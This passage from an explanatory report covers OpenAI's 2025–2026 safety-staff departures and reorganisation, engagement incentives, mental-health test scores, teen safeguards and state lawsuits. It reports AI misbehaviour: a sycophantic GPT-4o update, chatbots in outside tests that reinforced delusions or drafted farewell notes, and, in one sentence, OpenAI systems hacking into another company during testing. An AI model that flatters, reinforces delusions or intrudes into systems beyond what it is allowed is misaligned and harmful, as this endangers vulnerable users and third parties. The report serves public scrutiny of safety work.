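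OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that OpenAI builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and that it looks at whether people return because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is a reasonable account of most use, but a count of daily users does not distinguish a student who returns for help with calculus from someone who returns because they have nobody else to talk to.

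OpenAI could reach its target of 5% more daily users without anyone becoming dependent on ChatGPT. A person counts once a day whether they send one message or five hundred, so it could attract more people who each use it briefly. OpenAI would also lose few users by discouraging the most attached ones. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment. They probably make up a larger share of daily users, but even if all of them left, the loss would be small compared with the growth OpenAI wanted.

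The greater drawback is the effect on everyone else. If OpenAI makes the default model less flattering to protect a small minority, hundreds of millions of people get a less flattering chatbot, and many may use it less. One way to avoid this is to treat users differently, and OpenAI began letting them choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". But the people who most want a friendly chatbot may include those most at risk of relying on it.

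Some evidence counts against the word "impossible". Clinicians had rated the October model's answers better than GPT-4o's. The work also had support inside the company. Fidji Simo, one of its most senior executives, was leading a mental-health initiative a week before the news of Vallone's exit, according to Paoli. When Johannes Heidecke gave an internal presentation in June on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users, colleagues offered to help.

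Anthropic also competes for users, so moving there would not have removed the conflict entirely, although the company lists avoiding "excessive engagement" among its aims for Claude. The conflict at OpenAI is well documented, but the evidence linking it to Vallone's decision comes from two anonymous people.

### The shift of resources towards ChatGPT

Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The newspaper reported that Vallone, the economist Tom Cunningham and Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, had left over this shift.

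Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing credits before they can start a project. Several people close to the company said researchers who did not work on language models often had their requests refused or received too few credits to test their ideas. The teams behind the image generator DALL-E and the video generator Sora felt neglected because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT.

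Tworek's case fits this account well. Tworek had spent seven years at OpenAI and wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data without losing what they learned before. People close to Tworek said the leadership turned down requests for more staff and computing power, which led to a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Tworek left in January 2026 to pursue "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". Even in this case, the dispute was partly scientific, because Pachocki thought the existing language-model design was more promising.

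Cunningham's complaint was about independence rather than computing power. Cunningham suggested that OpenAI was straying from impartial economic research towards work that promoted the company.

The explanation fits Vallone least well. Vallone's research was about how ChatGPT should behave, and it involved training the language models that OpenAI was said to favour. The Financial Times did not report that Vallone was refused staff or computing power. The "code red" that Sam Altman declared in December over the need to improve ChatGPT cannot have prompted the exit either, because WIRED had reported in November that Vallone planned to leave.

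Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the newspaper's account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took up the majority of the company's computing power and investment, with hundreds of projects exploring questions beyond any single product. OpenAI gave no breakdown, and the claim depends heavily on what the company counts as foundational. Chen and the unhappy researchers could both be right if most of the computing power went to long-term research on language models while people with other ideas struggled to get any. Chen's published reply did not address Vallone or the mental-health work.

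MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East later wrote that several of the departures were linked, directly or indirectly, to disagreements over resources. It was summarising the Financial Times, so its article is not independent evidence.

A narrower version of the claim might still apply to Vallone. Even within ChatGPT, OpenAI could have put staff and computing power into features that attract users at the expense of research that protects them. That would be a dispute over priorities within the favoured product, whereas the ten employees described a retreat from long-term research.

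## OpenAI's safety staff and mental-health work after the departure

Another safety leader, Jan Leike, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before Vallone, in May 2024. He had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI much more capable than themselves. Leike said he resigned because safety had lost out to "shiny products", according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). The other co-head, Ilya Sutskever, left the same month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI had never given the team the resources it promised, according to *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024). That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the long-term risks of AI were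 still there. He suspected that the others had been "individually giving up" but could not speak for all of them, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024).

### Departures up to August 2026

On 11 February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the six or seven members elsewhere in the company. According to Çıtak's *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (2026), a spokesperson called this routine restructuring and said the members would do similar work in their new roles. Part of the team's job was to explain OpenAI's goals to staff and the public, so disbanding it probably reduced the company's safety research less than the team's name suggests, although some later coverage treats it as the successor to superalignment. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and was to study how the world would respond to human-level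 AI.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned that same week with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), which also covered exits at OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Tech Brew concluded that safety staff were leaving over ethical concerns, though it acknowledged that their exact reasons varied. Sharma's resignation shows that OpenAI is not alone in losing safety staff, but staff numbers from both companies would be needed to tell whether it loses them faster than Anthropic.

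Most of OpenAI's departures came in July. Achiam resigned, and four days later Gizmodo reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. None of these reports quotes the person leaving on their reasons.

Reporters tied Heidecke's exit to a reorganisation of the safety teams, but they did not establish which caused the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* places the reorganisation after the exit in one passage and before it in another. Heidecke might have left because the job had shrunk, or OpenAI might have reorganised the teams because Heidecke was about to leave.

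Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in July after less than a year, without a public announcement. Bakalar worked partly on how people interact with AI, a subject close to Vallone's. The Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reported the exit in the context of mounting safety concerns, but the connection is the newspaper's own, and Bakalar declined to comment. A person familiar with the role said that Bakalar had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and that there was no replacement. OpenAI replied that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team". Bakalar had made a similar point at a conference, saying that no AI developer should have just one person as its moral centre, but that argues for having more people do the work, and OpenAI now has no specialist in the role.

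Fidji Simo, who had been leading a mental-health initiative the previous November, also left in July, citing health reasons. Axios reported that Simo stayed on as an adviser. Vallone, Heidecke and Simo had each led part of the mental-health work, and all three had given up their posts by August. Only Simo had publicly explained why.

### Safety teams under a research executive

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the new structure in a memo to staff. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since made a permanent appointment.

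Chen argued that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He also said OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety harder to coordinate. The case for integration is fairly strong for mental health, because a written policy on distress changes ChatGPT's behaviour mainly through post-training. Staff who see a model only at the end can object to it or add filters, but they can do little about how it answers.

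According to The Next Web, unnamed critics argue instead that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. If the same executive is responsible for finishing a model and for hearing objections to it, that executive may give the objections less weight. Chen's point about faster releases could also support this view, since a tighter schedule leaves less room for delays. Gizmodo considered whether OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to launch products sooner but found no direct evidence.

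OpenAI's record does not clearly favour either structure. The company had a separate safety systems division in April 2025, when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts. Under the new structure, it slowed development of its next model, Astra, to strengthen internal security. Safety concerns could therefore still delay a model, but OpenAI acted only after its systems had hacked into another company during testing. The delay was also unrelated to how the model treated vulnerable users.

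Axios attributed the wider changes among OpenAI's executives more to strategy than to the general competition for AI talent. The company was preparing to go public and wanted to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. One source described the changes as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. This explanation fits OpenAI's replacement of its chief revenue officer with an executive from a cybersecurity firm, but it is less convincing for the safety staff, whose exits Axios treated separately.

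OpenAI's preparedness team assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### Later exits and the scale of the turnover

David Robinson explained his departure much more fully than most of the others. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October, he called the company's culture "broken". He wrote that OpenAI's habit of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's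 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a good example of what Robinson meant, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test for new releases until after that update had reached the public. Some harms, such as unusual delusions, are too rare to find before millions of people use a model, but expert testers had noticed something wrong with this update before its release.

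Around the same time, OpenAI fired three other safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny being the source of a leak to the press and say they followed the working norms of the time. They warn that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. The three worked on monitoring and testing advanced models rather than on users in distress, and Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the firings and Robinson's resignation.

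The rule-based rewards paper had ten authors, at least five of whom have left OpenAI: Vallone, Heidecke, Achiam, John Schulman and Lilian Weng. Schulman, a co-founder of the company, left in 2024. Weng preceded Heidecke as head of safety systems and later joined the start-up Thinking Machines.

The known departures of half the paper's authors in about two years are a poor guide to OpenAI's safety staff as a whole. All five had either co-founded the company or led a team, and rivals compete hardest for such people. Their exits also make the news, while a junior author can change jobs unnoticed, so the count is a minimum for this group.

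Nor did everyone who knew the methods leave. Jain, who took over from Heidecke, had written the safe-completions paper with Vallone and five others.

### Mental-health tests after Vallone

WIRED reported in November 2025 that Vallone's team would report to Heidecke while OpenAI looked for a replacement. The company does not appear to have named one publicly. After Heidecke left, Jain and Glaese became responsible for the safety teams, but neither is known to have taken over Vallone's job.

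In October 2025, OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, and it appears to have done so for its main ChatGPT models. GPT-5.2, released that December, scored higher than earlier versions on tests for self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. OpenAI also ran mental-health tests on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, and included them in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and in the October reports on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra.

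The *Beyond Simulations* results for GPT-5.2 showed that a model can score higher than the previous version without being the safest so far.

OpenAI also made the tests more demanding. The older kind used a fixed conversation and graded only the model's last answer. In the newer kind, a simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so the conversation can go in different directions, and OpenAI grades every answer along the way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published on 6 August, gives the share of answers that did not violate its safety policies:

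| Area | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 83.9% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

These scores, like those from October 2025, come from deliberately difficult cases. But the two sets cannot be compared, because the October scores came from the older kind of test.

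The self-harm row shows a large improvement in June and a partial reversal in August. The share of answers that broke the rules tripled between the June model and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 3.3% to 9.9%. If a model gives 20 answers in a long conversation, and each has the same, independent chance of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.967²⁰, or 49%, for the June model and 1 − 0.901²⁰, or 88%, for Sol. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both figures too high, but small differences per answer clearly accumulate over a long conversation.

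OpenAI acknowledged that the decline on self-harm was statistically significant and released the model anyway. It wrote that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and that it would investigate why the results differed. The simulated users may be harder to handle than real ones. The experiments may also have included too few relevant conversations to reveal a change, since OpenAI had estimated in 2025 that only 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The company did not say how large the experiments were.

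The older kind of test would not have revealed the problem, because the June model scored 93.7% on it for self-harm and Sol scored 93.4%. OpenAI's new test was therefore better, and the company published the result even though it was unflattering. But OpenAI still went ahead with the launch, within weeks of a reorganisation meant to give safety staff more say in such decisions.

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across OpenAI's safety evaluations. OpenAI reported significant gains in conversations about self-harm and violence where no single message reveals the danger. It also tested Astra with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations to catch risks that build up slowly, which earlier models often missed.

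On 23 September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a public test that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop. It covers emergencies as well as everyday stress, difficult relationships and support for someone else. Outsiders can run it themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's scores. OpenAI also said ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users. If 0.15% of them still showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, that would be 1.5 million people a week.

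The best outside evidence on the newer models is an evaluation that the research organisation Transluce published on 31 August. Its researchers simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of models from several companies. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours that the researchers defined with more than 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

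The models did worse when a user presented a crisis as a practical task. Some still helped with creative writing about suicide when the details suggested the user was describing their own plans, and a few helped write farewell notes. Transluce also found that, apart from banners listing sources of help, the consumer chatbots were not generally safer than the same models used through a developer interface.

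OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access, and OpenAI and Anthropic also supplied anonymised information about real use. This made the simulations more realistic but left the researchers partly dependent on the companies they were testing. The results suggest that progress continued after Vallone left. Models from rival companies improved too, so it is hard to credit any one person or team.

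### Safeguards for teenagers

Many of the new safeguards in 2026 were for users under 18. OpenAI applies stricter rules when it knows or predicts that a user is a minor, and trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. ChatGPT also encourages teenagers to take breaks, and parents can manage how their children use it. For users of any age, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships.

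In August, OpenAI published separate test scores for teenagers for the first time. GPT-5.6 Sol met the standard in 80.8% of difficult conversations about eating disorders, up from 63.5% for the June model. Its score for emotional reliance was 92.1%, compared with 93.7% for the June model, but OpenAI did not find the difference statistically significant. OpenAI reported that Astra then improved on Sol in all six areas tested, with some of the largest gains on eating disorders.

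In October 2026, the non-profit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" after finding that it failed in five key areas, as Bonifacic reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026).

On 30 October, OpenAI published a community safety report and announced further protections for teenagers. By then, it was facing lawsuits from several states.

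### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Unlike the families who had sued over what happened to particular users, the states are suing largely over how OpenAI described its product to the public.

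The Next Web reported in July that 42 state attorneys general were conducting a broader investigation of OpenAI and had served a subpoena covering advertising, user data and internal policies.

OpenAI responded to the October suits by citing its "industry-leading age-specific protections" and said it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The protections it introduced in 2026 may reduce future harm, but they do not refute the allegation that it had earlier called ChatGPT safe when it was not.
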